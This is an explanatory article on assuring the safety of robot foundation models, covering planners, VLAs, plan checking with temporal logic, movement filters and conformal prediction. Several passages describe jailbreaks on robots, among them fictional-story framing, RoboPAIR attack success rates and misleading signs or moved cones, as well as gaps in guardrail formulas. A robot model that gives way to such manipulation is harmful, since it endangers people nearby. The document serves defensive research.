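# Safety assurance for robot foundation models in open environments

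## What robot foundation models are and what assuring them means

A foundation model is a large neural network that developers pretrain on broad data and then adapt to many tasks, through further training or the wording of an instruction. *A Comprehensive Survey on Physical Risk Control* (Kojima, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) uses the term in this sense and traces it to language processing, from which the method spread to images, video and sound. *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* (Lee, 2026) dates the method's later arrival in robotics to July 2023, when Google announced RT-2, a language-and-image model it had trained to produce robot movements directly. Before that, engineers mostly wrote rules for each robot or trained a smaller network for one job.

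Assuring such a robot means giving people a justified claim about how it will behave. Engineers have long known how to do this for a factory arm that repeats one movement behind a fence. It is harder for a robot that takes spoken orders in a building full of people, partly because of where the robot works and partly because of how its model can fail.

### One instruction through two designs

Suppose a wheeled robot with one arm is in a hospital corridor, where a folding chair, a cardboard box and a linen trolley stand along the wall. A nurse tells it to "clear the corridor".

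In one design, called a language-model planner, a language model receives the nurse's sentence, the camera images and a list of functions that the robot's builders have written: go to a place, grasp an object, put it down, ask a person. The model returns the steps as text, "go to the chair, grasp the chair, go to the storeroom, put the chair down", and so on for the box and the trolley. Other software moves the robot. A navigation program looks up the storeroom on the scene map (the robot's record of the places and objects around it) and computes a route, and a grasping program works out where the fingers should close. *Modular Safety Guardrails Are Necessary for Foundation-Model-Enabled Robots in the Real World* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes early planners that matched instructions to a fixed library of skills in this way. The developer documentation for a current planner, Google's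 *Gemini Robotics ER*, gives the example "put the apple in the bowl", which the planner turns into steps to locate, grasp and place.

After each step the planner must also judge from the camera whether the step worked, which is harder than it sounds. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) reports Google's own tests of its newest planner on video of tasks under way. The planner assigned frames to the correct one of five progress bands 57.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing. It did better at finding the moment of a particular event, such as when to stop pouring coffee, with 91.3% accuracy.

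The other design, the vision-language-action model or VLA, takes the same sentence and the same images and returns numbers. Li, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Language-Action Safety*, describe three parts that modern VLAs share. A visual encoder turns each camera image into lists of numbers. A language-model backbone combines these with the words of the instruction and, in many systems, with readings from the robot's joints. An action decoder turns the result into commands, for example a small shift of the gripper. Some decoders produce a short run of future actions at once before the cameras supply a new view. In symbols, the model is a probability distribution

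$$\pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)$$

over the next action $a_t$, given everything observed so far, $o_{\le t}$, and the instruction $l$, with $\theta$ standing for the network's weights. Most developers train it by behaviour cloning. People steer robots through tasks, and training adjusts $\theta$ to minimise

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(a_t \mid o_{\le t},\, l)\right],$$

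which makes the demonstrators' actions as probable as possible. The formula rewards imitation and nothing else. If no demonstrator ever stopped because an instruction made no sense, the training data held no example of stopping.

The two designs allow different safety checks. A planner produces its list of steps before the robot moves, so a program can reject a list that breaks a rule such as "never put anything in front of a fire door." A VLA's output cannot be checked this way, because the commands for the next second do not show which room the chair is going to. A separate controller can still keep the arm from moving too fast or hitting the wall.

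Gemini Robotics ER 2, the planner that Hansen and Xu tested, came out in July 2026. Its model card, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics ER 2* (2026), lists text, images, video and sound as inputs and text as the only output. Current VLAs include Gemini Robotics 2 and Gemini Robotics On-Device 2, a version that runs on the robot's own hardware. Parada's *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (2026) presents Gemini Robotics 2 as able to control an entire humanoid. Another current VLA, π0.7 from the American start-up Physical Intelligence, joins an open language model of four billion parameters to a network of 860 million parameters that generates the motions, according to The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included*.

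The newest systems combine the designs. Gemini Robotics ER 2 plans and tracks the task and hands each movement to a VLA. In *VoLo* (2026), a research system, the planner can call a VLA as one of several tools, alongside perception models and simple routines for grasping and placing. The planner keeps monitoring while the robot moves, and holds the robot still when it needs more time to work out the next step. *Towards Long-horizon Embodied Agents with Tool-Aligned Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) goes further and gives the VLA only short, bounded subtasks, with a report back to the planner. One reason to combine them is that a VLA alone can fail at long jobs. Exame's *Startup cria robô capaz de realizar tarefas sem programação prévia* (2026) reports that π0.7 cannot make toast from start to finish on a single command, though it can with step-by-step guidance. "Clear the corridor" is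 also a single command for a long job. A combined system can fail because the planner's list of steps is wrong or because the robot carries out a correct list badly, and a check on the plan will catch only the first kind of failure.

### Why an open environment changes the problem

An environment is open when nobody can list its objects, people and events in advance. Kojima and colleagues contrast open environments with the closed factories and laboratories of most earlier robotics, which keep out people and stray objects and where the emergency stop button is enough to handle most incidents. In a home or café, people are always within the robot's reach and have to carry on living or working there after an accident. A hospital corridor is also open, because patients walk through it, someone may leave an oxygen cylinder against the wall, and a child may climb into a cardboard box.

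A cage would protect the patients, but it would also keep the robot away from the objects it has to clear. The stop button still matters, but a robot that stops in a corridor blocks it. A fixed program would need the shape and position of every object in advance, as well as a definition of "clear", which depends on who gives the order. The nurse means chairs and trolleys, but a firefighter would mean people, and a soldier would mean something else.

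Conventional safety controls remain useful against the hazards they address. Limits on speed and force work whatever action the model outputs. But Kim and colleagues argue that these controls depend on somebody having defined the unsafe conditions first. A filter that prevents collisions cannot detect that handing over a knife is dangerous in a particular situation, or that a soft toy does not belong on a hot stove.

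Each added yes-or-no condition doubles the number of combinations to test. Ten conditions (door open or shut, floor wet or dry, and so on) give 1,024 combinations, which a team could test one by one. Thirty give more than a billion, and the corridor has more than thirty. Kim and colleagues conclude that exhaustive specification and testing are infeasible in such settings. They add that rare, severe failures dominate the risk but seldom appear in real-world data. The general problem is called distribution shift, a difference between the conditions of training or calibration and those of use. The model card for the smaller VLA, Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics On-Device 2* (2026), lists a limited ability to generalise to tasks outside the training distribution. The product page for the larger model, *Gemini Robotics 2*, advertises tasks that the model has not been trained on.

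Such claims are hard to check, even for the developer. Physical Intelligence showed π0.7 loading a sweet potato into an air fryer as an example of combining old skills in a new way. Exame reports success rates of 5% without instructions and 95% with human guidance. The company's team found two training episodes in which a robot closed an air fryer, as well as outside footage in which a robot arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle in. The Decoder points out that the outside footage looks very much like the supposedly new task. The team concedes that its dataset is so large that it can hardly say for certain which tasks are new. A good score on "unfamiliar" tasks is therefore weaker evidence of how a model will perform in an open environment than it appears.

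Builders can make the environment less open, for example by running the robot only at night, on one ward, with three kinds of object. Each restriction makes the robot easier to assure but less useful, and much of the engineering work is deciding how much to restrict.

### Hallucination, false confidence and jailbreaking

DARPA, the US defence research agency, lists three failures of these models together in its SAFRON solicitation, but each needs its own definition because each requires a separate test.

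Hallucination is an output that treats something as present, possible or done when it is not. The corridor robot's planner hallucinates if it writes "put the chair in the storeroom" on a floor that has no storeroom. Google warns in its documentation that its planners can hallucinate, especially when the prompt is ambiguous or the input is unlike the training data. In a VLA, the error shows up as movement. *ConflictVLA-Bench* (Hou, Wu and Chang, 2026) tested eight VLAs on simulated tasks with false premises, such as a missing object or a physically impossible action. It compared each attempt with a run by the same model from the same starting position with a valid instruction. The false premises cut completion of the original task by at least 17.3 percentage points in every model and by 56.2 points in OpenVLA, a well-known open model. But even when a model had completed the valid task and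 failed the impossible one, the arm often still headed for the original target, and its first twenty actions stayed close to those of the valid run. Adding an instruction to check the premises first did not reliably help. A failed task is therefore poor evidence of a refusal, though the experiment measured only behaviour in a simulator, not what the network represents internally.

False confidence is stated or implied certainty higher than the rate at which the model is right. Suppose the planner labels the oxygen cylinder "empty, 95% certain" and the arm drags it away by the valve. If labels at that level of certainty turn out right only 70% of the time, the model is falsely confident. In general, it is so whenever

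$$P(\text{right} \mid \text{stated certainty } p) < p.$$

The cylinder may really have been empty, but the stated confidence was still wrong, and a single case can't reveal that error. Low accuracy is different from false confidence. A planner that judged progress correctly 57% of the time and reported 57% certainty would be inaccurate but well calibrated. Many robots report no confidence figure, and their certainty is implied when they proceed without asking anyone. Kim and colleagues list poorly calibrated uncertainty among the weaknesses of current models and note that conventional uncertainty measures do not capture well whether a generated output is trustworthy.

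Jailbreaking is wording or placing inputs so that a model does what its safeguards should prevent. For example, a visitor tells the corridor robot that there is a fire drill and that its job is to push the linen trolley against the emergency exit. The robot does so, even though its instructions forbid blocking exits. Without such a safeguard, this would be ordinary misuse. Li and colleagues explain that robots are exposed to jailbreaking because a VLA inherits the weaknesses of the language model inside it, and an attacker can manipulate its camera images or even its joint readings. A content filter also cannot take back a movement the way it can withhold a sentence.

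A hallucination is an error in what the model outputs, false confidence is an error in how certain it is, and a jailbreak is an effect that somebody provokes. One event can involve all three. A prankster tapes a sign reading "storeroom" to the door of a stairwell, the planner accepts the sign without asking anyone, and the chair goes down the stairs despite a rule against leaving objects there. The distinction matters for testing because a tester can find a hallucination by comparing one output with the world, but needs many outputs with known answers to measure false confidence. A jailbreak may never appear in ordinary use unless somebody attempts one.

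### Claims, assumptions and evidence

Assurance is a justified claim about how a system will behave, with its assumptions and its evidence stated. An assurance case is the structured argument that connects them. An invented one for the corridor robot might read:

- Claim: on this ward, the robot never puts an object down within one metre of a fire door.
- Assumptions: the scene map shows every fire door in its true place, and the robot puts objects down only where a plan that the checking program has passed tells it to.
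- Evidence: a proof that the checking program rejects every plan with such a placement, and a survey of the ward that found the map correct.

If the map is right and every plan goes through the check, the robot won't put an object by an exit. Writing out this argument also exposes its gaps. It doesn't cover a trolley that rolls towards the door after the robot lets go. If a builder moves a door, the map becomes wrong, and somebody has to notice. If the robot hallucinates a storeroom, the argument covers that error only when it would lead the robot to leave the chair by an exit.

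Good behaviour in a test does not amount to an assured safety claim, as Google's own pages show. Hansen and Xu found that their planner halts a humanoid when a person comes near and resumes once the area is clear. Parada calls this kind of stopping a key requirement in safety standards for robots that work beside people. Yet Google DeepMind's safety page, *Responsibly advancing AI and robotics*, describes its models' stopping for people as ongoing research and "not a guaranteed safety-rated system". The planner's model card also rules out safety-critical uses, such as healthcare, so the nurse's robot would probably need a different model.

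Assumptions about the model can also stop being true. Google retired the previous version of its planner on August 31, 2026, a month after releasing the new one. Physical Intelligence offers outside developers its latest models over a network connection and lists rapid updating among the advantages (*Frontier Models for Every Robot*, 2026). Each update may invalidate the earlier tests that a developer's assurance case relies on. Separate safety layers reduce this problem because a check that does not depend on the model remains valid when the model changes. Google DeepMind recommends such layers for its on-device VLA, and Kim and colleagues argue that robots in the real world need them.

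The evidence in a safety case can come from several kinds of work, and more of one kind seldom makes up for a lack of another. A proof can cover every plan that anyone could write down, but it assumes the map is accurate. A year of night shifts without incident is good evidence that the robot can handle chairs and trolleys, but little evidence that it will stay safe if a visitor tampers with its surroundings using tape.

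| Kind of evidence | Question it can answer | Applied to the corridor robot |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | Does a rule hold in every case that the formal description covers? | Can any plan that passes the check put an object by a mapped fire door? |
| Statistical guarantee | How often, at most, will an error occur if new cases resemble the calibration data? | How often will the robot go ahead with a wrong plan instead of asking? |
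| Robot experiment | What did this robot do under these conditions? | In how many of 200 attempts did it leave the doors free? |
| Simulation | How does behaviour vary over many scenes, including ones too dangerous to stage? | What happens when smoke hides the door? |
| Adversarial test | Can someone with a given level of skill and access make the system fail? | Can a visitor talk the robot into blocking the exit? |
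| Field record | What has gone wrong in real use, and over how many hours? | How many exits did it block in a year of night shifts? |

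## Checking a robot's plan by proof

Once a robot foundation model has proposed a plan or movement, engineers can prove that the proposal obeys a set of written rules. A proof about the model itself would be better, for example that no camera image or instruction can make it block a fire exit, but robot foundation models are far too large for this.

### Why the network itself is out of reach

A safety property of a neural network usually has the form

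$$x \in D_{in} \implies f(x) \in D_{out},$$

as *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025) sets out. Here $f$ is the network, $D_{in}$ is a set of inputs and $D_{out}$ is the set of acceptable outputs. A verifier is a program that searches for an input in $D_{in}$ whose output falls outside $D_{out}$. If it can show that no such input exists, the property holds for the whole set, and nobody has to run the inputs one by one.

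The search can take a lot of computation. Many networks consist of ReLU units, which pass on positive numbers and turn negative ones into zero. Verifying these networks is NP-complete, as *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026) explains. In the worst case, a verifier that always reaches an answer has to consider each unit both on and off, so the work grows exponentially with the number of units. Faster verifiers replace the exact network with a simpler approximation and sometimes finish without an answer.

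An annual competition gives an idea of the size of networks that verification tools are now tested on. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) lists an image classifier with 138 million parameters as the largest network. One set of tests uses two vision transformers, which are closer relatives of the networks inside a VLA. They had at most 76,000 parameters in two or three layers, and their designers kept them small because transformers are hard to verify. The property to be checked was also modest: changing each colour value in a small picture by up to 1/255 of its range should not change the label. π0.7 has almost five billion parameters, about 64,000 times as many as the larger of these transformers.

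Language makes verification even harder, because a verifier that can only query a language model must, in the worst case, try every input. The number of inputs grows exponentially with their length (*From Transformers to Weighted Automata*, 2026). With a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, there are about $10^{94}$ possible instructions of twenty pieces.

Faster computers would not solve the problem of writing down $D_{in}$, because nobody can define "every image of a corridor with a fire exit in it" in terms of pixel values.

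In *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety*, Corsi, Kim and Fox (2026) split the robot's controller in two so that only the smaller part needs a proof. A large model condenses the camera image and the instruction into a short list of numbers between −1 and 1. A tiny network, with two layers of 32 units, takes this list together with laser distances or the robot's position and computes the movement. The verifier checks the tiny network against every value the list could take, so the result holds even if the large model hallucinates.

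In simulation, the verifier certified between 78.9% and 99.4% of the possible inputs, depending on the task, in less than an hour each time. For the remaining inputs, a runtime check replaces unsafe movements. With that check on, no simulated run broke a rule, and 18 runs on a physical robot produced no collisions, compared with a collision rate of 27.8% without it. The certificate is not quite a proof, because the verifier works by sampling and allows errors in up to 0.5% of the certified region. The runtime check also reduced task success from 80.1% to 68.2% in the version with a VLA. The rules can cover only what the robot's simple sensors measure, so Corsi and colleagues cannot yet express a rule such as keeping a glass away from the edge of a table.

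### Writing a rule that a program can check

Another approach checks each plan the network produces, without changing the network. The rules must be written in a language that can express the order of events, since a robot may be allowed to drive past a fire exit but not to stop there. Temporal logic is such a language. Its basic statements, called atomic propositions, are true or false at each step of a plan. For example, goto(region 2) is true at a step when the robot drives to region 2. A few operators combine these statements.

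| Operator | Meaning | Example for the corridor robot |
|---|---|---|
| $\neg p$ | $p$ is false | The robot is not parked |
| $p \wedge q$ | $p$ and $q$ are both true | It is parked and its gripper is empty |
| $p \rightarrow q$ | If $p$ is true, so is $q$ | If it holds a chair, it drives slowly |
| $X\,p$ | $p$ is true at the next step | It lets go next |
| $F\,p$ | $p$ is true now or at some later step | It reaches the storeroom at some point |
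| $G\,p$ | $p$ is true now and at every later step | It always keeps off the stairs |
| $p\;U\;q$ | $p$ stays true until $q$ becomes true, which must happen | It holds the chair until it is in the storeroom |

Suppose the scene map of the nurse's ward has three regions. Region 1 is the corridor, region 2 is the storeroom, and region 3 is the floor in front of the emergency exit. The rule "never block an emergency exit" becomes

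$$G\,\neg\,\text{parked}(\text{region 3}),$$

where parked(region 3) is true when the robot has stopped in region 3 to wait. A program turns this formula into an automaton, a simple machine that reads the plan one step at a time. This one needs only two states. It starts in "rule kept", moves to "rule broken" if it reads parked(region 3), and then stays there.

The planner proposes the plan grasp(chair), goto(region 3), goto(region 2), release(chair), parked(region 2). The robot goes past the exit on its way to the storeroom without stopping. The automaton finishes in the "rule kept" state, so the plan passes.

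On another day the planner adds a return trip so the robot can wait near the nurse: grasp(chair), goto(region 3), goto(region 2), release(chair), goto(region 3), parked(region 3). The last step moves the automaton to "rule broken", and the program rejects the plan. Replacing that step with goto(region 1), parked(region 1) fixes the plan. The chair still ends up in the storeroom, and the robot waits in the corridor.

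The check takes a single pass through the plan and doesn't involve the planner, so a given plan gets the same result whether it came from a sound, faulty or jailbroken model. This kind of checker can also reject a plan that names a storeroom missing from the map, because no proposition exists for that place. It cannot detect false confidence, because the plan doesn't record the planner's confidence.

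The choice of formula affects how useful the robot remains. The formula $G\,\neg\,\text{goto}(\text{region 3})$ would also keep the exit clear, but the robot could never reach the storeroom.

### RoboGuard

A fixed list of formulas soon goes out of date in a building where people and furniture move. *Safety Guardrails for LLM-Enabled Robots* (Ravichandran, Robey and colleagues, 2025) presents RoboGuard, a guardrail for robots with language-model planners. It uses a second language model to write the formulas, and checks plans before the robot carries them out.

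Before the robot starts work, a designer supplies general rules in plain English and a description of the robot's functions. The main tests used three rules: respect privacy, do not physically harm anyone, and avoid potentially hazardous areas. While the robot works, its mapping software maintains a graph of the scene. The graph contains regions where the robot can drive and objects such as chairs and people. Its links show which regions connect and where the robot can reach each object.

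The second model receives the rules, the functions and the current map, but never the user's message. Ravichandran and colleagues call it the "root-of-trust" model. A user who has talked the planner into a harmful plan has no direct way to talk to this model as well. It goes through the rules one at a time, writes out its reasoning, and produces formulas for this particular building, for example that the robot must never go to region 1. RoboGuard joins the formulas into one:

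$$\phi_{\text{safe}} = \phi^{(1)} \wedge \phi^{(2)} \wedge \dots \wedge \phi^{(n)}.$$

The next stage, called control synthesis, uses no language model. A program translates the proposed plan into a sequence of propositions, builds an automaton from $\phi_{\text{safe}}$, and runs the plan through it. A plan that passes goes to the robot unchanged. If there is a conflict, the safety formula takes priority. Ravichandran and colleagues aim to follow the proposed plan as closely as safety allows, and they adapt an earlier method for planning under conflicting rules. However, the simplified algorithm they print returns only the safety formula after a conflict. A repair like the one above, in which the chair still reaches the storeroom, would need the fuller method. They prove that the output satisfies $\phi_{\text{safe}}$ for any input plan.

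The tests used a planner based on GPT-4o and seven kinds of harmful behaviour, including blocking an emergency exit and driving into a person. Each behaviour had ten wordings, and each wording ran in three kinds of simulated environment, for a total of 210 attempts per attack. One attack presented the request as part of a fictional story. Another, RoboPAIR, used a language model to write and refine the jailbreak. The strongest version of RoboPAIR had access to the map and RoboGuard's formulas.

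| Test | Without RoboGuard | With RoboGuard |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe plans executed, direct request | 1.3% | 0.2% |
| Unsafe plans executed, fictional story | 82.3% | 0.9% |
| Unsafe plans executed, RoboPAIR | 92.3% | 2.3% |
| Unsafe plans executed, RoboPAIR with full view of RoboGuard | not applicable | 5.2% |
| Unsafe plans executed, RoboPAIR on a physical robot | 100% | 0% |
| Safe tasks completed, simulated and physical | 100% | 100% |

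The reduction in simulation is large, but it was measured with one planner and doesn't show how RoboGuard compares with other guardrails. The physical result is weaker evidence than it looks because it comes from 35 harmful requests to a small wheeled robot. If the true failure rate were the 2.3% found in simulation, 35 independent attempts would still produce no failures about 44% of the time. Ravichandran and colleagues attribute the better physical result to easier scenes.

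RoboGuard also seems to need little computation. Each check took one query to the language model and about 4,300 tokens, whereas attackers that adapted to RoboGuard needed 15 queries and between 20,000 and 53,000 tokens. The perfect score on safe tasks calls for more caution, because each setting had only ten such tasks and none involved moving anything. The robot had to look at something and report back, such as by counting the chairs in a room. Overly strict formulas would probably interfere more with a job like clearing a corridor, where the robot has to work close to places where it must not stop.

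The designer can change the rules to suit the setting. With rules for disaster response, such as staying out of first responders' way, unsafe execution under RoboPAIR attacks fell from 97.5% to 2.5%, and the robot still completed all the safe tasks.

RoboGuard depends heavily on how well its second model reasons. In simulated office buildings, RoboPAIR succeeded in 4.3% of attempts against the normal system. Ravichandran and colleagues then stopped the model from writing out its reasoning, without changing the control synthesis or its proof, and the success rate rose to 12.8%. When they also made the model's outputs more random, the rate reached 25.7%.

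### Filtering movements

A VLA gives the checker no list of steps, so any proof has to concern the movement itself. The usual tool is a control barrier function. Let $x$ be the state of the robot and its surroundings, such as the positions of the gripper and a vase. An engineer defines a function $h(x)$ that is positive when the state is safe, zero at the boundary and negative beyond it. The filter allows only commands that satisfy

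$$\dot{h}(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

where $\dot{h}$ is the rate at which $h$ changes and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The robot may approach the boundary, but it has to slow down on the way.

Suppose $h$ is the distance in metres between the gripper and the vase, and $\alpha(h)=10h$. At 10 centimetres the gripper may approach at up to one metre per second. At one centimetre the limit is a tenth of that, and at zero the gripper can't approach at all. Solving the inequality gives $h(t) \ge h(0)e^{-10t}$, so the distance stays above zero for as long as the robot runs, provided it starts above zero.

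The filter should also interfere as little as possible. At each step it solves

$$u_{\text{safe}} = \arg\min_u \|u - u_{\text{VLA}}\|^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \dot{h}(x) \ge -\alpha(h(x)),$$

which means that it picks the allowed command closest to the one from the VLA. If the VLA's command is already allowed, nothing changes.

*VLSA* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) added such a filter to π0.5, an earlier VLA in the same series as π0.7, without retraining it. A vision-language model uses the instruction and the image to identify the obstacle most likely to get in the way. A detector then locates that obstacle in the image, and depth cameras give its 3D position. The program encloses the obstacle in one ellipsoid and the gripper in another, and derives $h$ from the distance between them. Computing the correction takes 0.356 milliseconds per step, under 2% of the control cycle.

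Hu and colleagues tested the filter on 32 simulated scenarios with 50 starting arrangements each. When the robot could both move and turn its gripper, the share of runs without a collision rose from 17.1% to 68.9%. Task success rose from 57.8% to 67.5%, partly because the arm no longer knocked obstacles over in front of the object it had to pick up. On the longest tasks, however, success fell from 54.3% to 46.3%. The filter can cause a distribution shift of its own. Hu and colleagues observed that it can push the arm into positions that were rare in the VLA's training data, such as unusually high ones, and that the VLA may then fail to recover.

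A theorem guarantees that the gripper will not hit the obstacle if the system has identified the right obstacle and the ellipsoids completely enclose the obstacle and the gripper. These assumptions did not always hold, and almost a third of the runs ended with a collision. Sometimes the vision-language model named the wrong object, the detector got the obstacle's position wrong, or the program trimmed away too many of the measured points. The filter also constrains only the gripper, so the rest of the arm could still hit something.

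### How a valid proof can leave an exit blocked

Proofs about plans depend on similar assumptions. Suppose the ward has a second emergency exit behind a curtain, and the mapping software records the floor in front of it as region 4, an ordinary stretch of corridor. A plan that ends with parked(region 4) satisfies $G\,\neg\,\text{parked}(\text{region 3})$. The proof is correct, but the parked robot blocks patients from leaving through that exit.

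RoboGuard's formulas depend on the robot's map, as one physical trial showed. A jailbroken planner had orders to find a person and drive into them. The map contained no people at first, so RoboGuard imposed no restriction and the robot explored. Once the mapping software added a person, RoboGuard produced a formula that kept the robot away. This worked because the person appeared on the map in time. Ravichandran and colleagues list an accurate map among RoboGuard's requirements and leave the protection of the robot's perception to other safeguards.

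The formula can also be wrong when the map is right. The formula for the ward has a gap, because parked describes the robot and not the things it carries. The plan grasp(chair), goto(region 3), release(chair), goto(region 1), parked(region 1) passes the check and leaves a chair against the emergency exit. A further formula could forbid the robot to release anything in region 3, but somebody would have to anticipate the problem to write it.

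RoboGuard's instructions to its second model contain a similar difficulty. For rules about blocking a place $a$, they suggest formulas such as

$$G(\text{goto}(a) \rightarrow F\,\neg\,\text{goto}(a)).$$

The formula is meant to require that a robot that goes to $a$ leaves again. Read literally, with one action per step, it only requires a later step at which the robot is not driving to $a$, so a robot that drives to the exit and then stays there to answer a question would pass. The operator $F$ also sets no deadline, so even a correct version would allow the robot to stay at the exit throughout a fire, as long as it left eventually.

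Ravichandran and colleagues trace RoboGuard's failures to missing or inadequate formulas, since the control synthesis enforces whatever formulas it receives. Some of the missed cases required the model to recognise that a hammer can be a weapon. The 2.3% in the table is therefore an error rate for translating general rules into logic, measured on particular buildings and attacks. An assurance case for a robot with RoboGuard could rely on the proof for enforcement but would need test results for translation, and the overall claim would be no stronger than those results. The logic still helps engineers because they can read a short formula and notice that it omits the chair, which they could not do by reading a network's weights.

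### Taking rules from what the camera sees

If the map and the rules may both be incomplete, the robot could try to work out the rules from what is in front of it. CORE, a system by an overlapping team, does this without a prebuilt map (Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues, 2026, *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*). The robot receives only broad guidance, such as following the social norms of pedestrians. A vision-language model then marks regions of the camera image as safe or unsafe, using a small vocabulary. For example, ON(floor) might be safe and AROUND(wet floor sign) unsafe. BETWEEN(cones) covers the gaps in a row of traffic cones, which an ordinary obstacle detector would treat as free space.

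Other software finds these regions in the image and projects them onto a grid of floor cells 20 centimetres wide. It estimates the probability that a cell is safe from the number of times the camera has seen points there marked safe or unsafe:

$$P(\text{safe}) = \frac{n_{\text{safe}}}{n_{\text{safe}} + n_{\text{unsafe}}}.$$

Cells with a probability of at least 0.5 form the safe area. The function $h$ is the distance to the edge of that area, and a control barrier filter keeps the robot inside.

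In 60 simulated trials in a warehouse, a hospital and a residential area, CORE behaved correctly in 95.0%. In the more informative half of the trials, where the robot's controller was heading somewhere unsafe, CORE prevented the violation in 93.3%. The same filter with rules written before the robot had seen the place prevented 16.6%, and a filter that only avoided obstacles prevented none. On a physical four-legged robot, CORE handled 26 of 30 trials correctly. All the failures, in simulation and on the robot, came from wrong rules or from rules applied to the wrong area of floor, and none came from the filter itself. RoboGuard and VLSA showed the same division of errors.

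The robot must also recognise a hazard before reaching it, because the filter's guarantee assumes that a new observation never reclassifies the ground under the robot as unsafe. The vision-language model took 4.1 seconds per image on average. At one metre per second, the robot would travel about four metres in that time, roughly the safe starting distance that Ravichandran and colleagues assume in their analysis. In some simulated failures, the model identified the hazard too late.

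They include such perception errors in the guarantee, which makes it probabilistic. They calculate that at least 90% of trajectories will stay in the safe area, provided that the model detects hazards about as often as it did in calibration. The calibration data came from 100 images of their own test settings, so it might not represent a hospital with unfamiliar signs. The 90% guarantee accounts for the chance that the robot misses a hazard, which RoboGuard's theorem leaves out. It is therefore probably more informative for a robot in an unfamiliar building, although it sounds much weaker than RoboGuard's "always".

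Taking rules from a camera also gives anybody who can rearrange the scene some influence over those rules. Moving a row of cones could open a forbidden area or close a corridor. In *Building Trustworthy Household Robots through Open-World Safety*, Tsai, Lyu and colleagues (2026) propose that robots keep the safety requirement separate from both the task and the observations. A warning label could then activate or refine a restriction but not rewrite it. The restriction would stay in force until an authorised person changed it or the robot had verified physical evidence that it no longer applied. This position paper reports no experiments and leaves open whether a VLA would preserve the separation when instructions conflict.

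The main example Tsai and colleagues give is a household robot that has to move a desk lamp whose cord has caught around the handle of a glass pitcher. The robot recognises both objects and plans an arm movement that touches neither the pitcher nor the table. The movement passes the collision check, but the cord tightens and the pitcher falls. Better object recognition alone would not prevent this accident. Tsai and colleagues argue that a passed check shows only that an action satisfied one representation of the requirement, given the evidence available at the time.

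They add that a robot with the right rule may no longer have a safe way to obey it. In CORE, the filter can always find an allowed command because standing still counts as one. But a robot standing still can block an emergency exit, and a sudden stop can also do harm. Tsai and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm carrying water stopped in 0.73 seconds and spilled it. When the controller accounted for the liquid's movement, the arm took 0.87 seconds to stop and the water tilted by 5.3 degrees instead of 22.3.

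For the lamp, they suggest that the robot look from another angle or ask the user whenever an unresolved detail could change which action is safe. Until it has determined where the cord runs, it should keep to movements that are safe wherever the cord runs, or leave the lamp alone. They also propose a paired test in which the request and the positions of the lamp and pitcher stay the same and only the cord's route changes. A robot can pass only if it recognizes that it hasn't yet determined the route.

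## Statistical guarantees that a robot asks for help when unsure

The household robot with the tangled lamp cord should ask its owner before it lifts the lamp, so it has to detect that it is unsure. Language models assign a probability to every possible next piece of text, and these probabilities look like measures of confidence. A builder could have the robot ask whenever its best option has a probability below 90%. That works only if options rated at 90% are right nine times in ten.

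### Why the model's own probabilities mislead

A language model computes the probability of a sentence $y$ by multiplying the probabilities of its pieces $\sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_k$:

$$p(y) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} p(\sigma_i \mid \sigma_1, \dots, \sigma_{i-1}).$$

A language model calculates the probability of a sentence by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens, so each extra token tends to lower the result. "Put the chair in the storeroom" will usually score higher than "put the chair in the storeroom behind the lift", even if the nurse giving the instruction meant the second. Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) avoid this in *Robots That Ask For Help* by turning planning into a multiple-choice test. The model writes four different next steps, each labelled with a letter, and its confidence in a step is the probability it assigns to that letter. On simulated tasks with vague quantities, such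 as "a few blocks", a robot using letter probabilities asked for help 79% of the time, while one using sentence probabilities had to ask every time.

Labelling the options with letters also introduces bias, and Ren and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 favoured options D and E over A and B. Their main model, PaLM 2, tended to choose the top drawer when a person mentioned only "the drawer". *CoFineLLM* (Wang, Vorobeychik and Kantaros, 2025) tested a small open model, Gemma 3, on navigation tasks in a simulated grid. Before training on these tasks, the model put high confidence in a wrong action on every test question.

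The probabilities can also make a robot too cautious. Ren and colleagues tried a rule that treats them as accurate. It adds options, starting with the most probable, until their probabilities sum to the target success rate. When a robot arm sorted toy food, setting the target to 58% got 76% of plans right, and setting it to 75% made the robot ask for help at 87% of steps. In simulation, the same rule did not consistently reach its target, so a fixed adjustment would not correct both errors.

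### Setting the threshold from past cases

Conformal prediction ignores what the model's numbers are supposed to mean and measures how they behave on cases with known answers. Engineers collect $N$ calibration cases, each with an instruction, a scene and a list of options, and a person marks the correct option. Each case then gets a score,

$$s_i = 1 - \hat{f}(x_i)_{y_i},$$

where $\hat{f}(x_i)_{y_i}$ is the model's confidence in the correct option $y_i$. A score near 0 means that the model strongly favoured the right option, and a score near 1 means that it almost ruled that option out.

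The engineers choose an acceptable error rate $\epsilon$, sort the scores and take the $k$-th smallest as $q$, where

$$k = \lceil (N+1)(1-\epsilon) \rceil.$$

In a new case $x$, the robot keeps every option in which the model's confidence is at least $1-q$:

$$C(x) = \{\, y : \hat{f}(x)_y \ge 1 - q \,\}.$$

If one option remains, the robot goes ahead with it. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

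This works because, if the new case comes from the same source as the calibration cases, its score is equally likely to land in any of the $N+1$ positions when sorted with the other $N$. The chance that it is no larger than $q$ is therefore at least $k/(N+1)$, which is at least $1-\epsilon$. When the score is no larger than $q$, the model's confidence in the correct option is at least $1-q$, so the set contains that option.

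The argument assumes exchangeability, which means that the $N+1$ cases would be just as probable in any other order. Independent draws from the same distribution satisfy this assumption. The argument does not require the model to be accurate.

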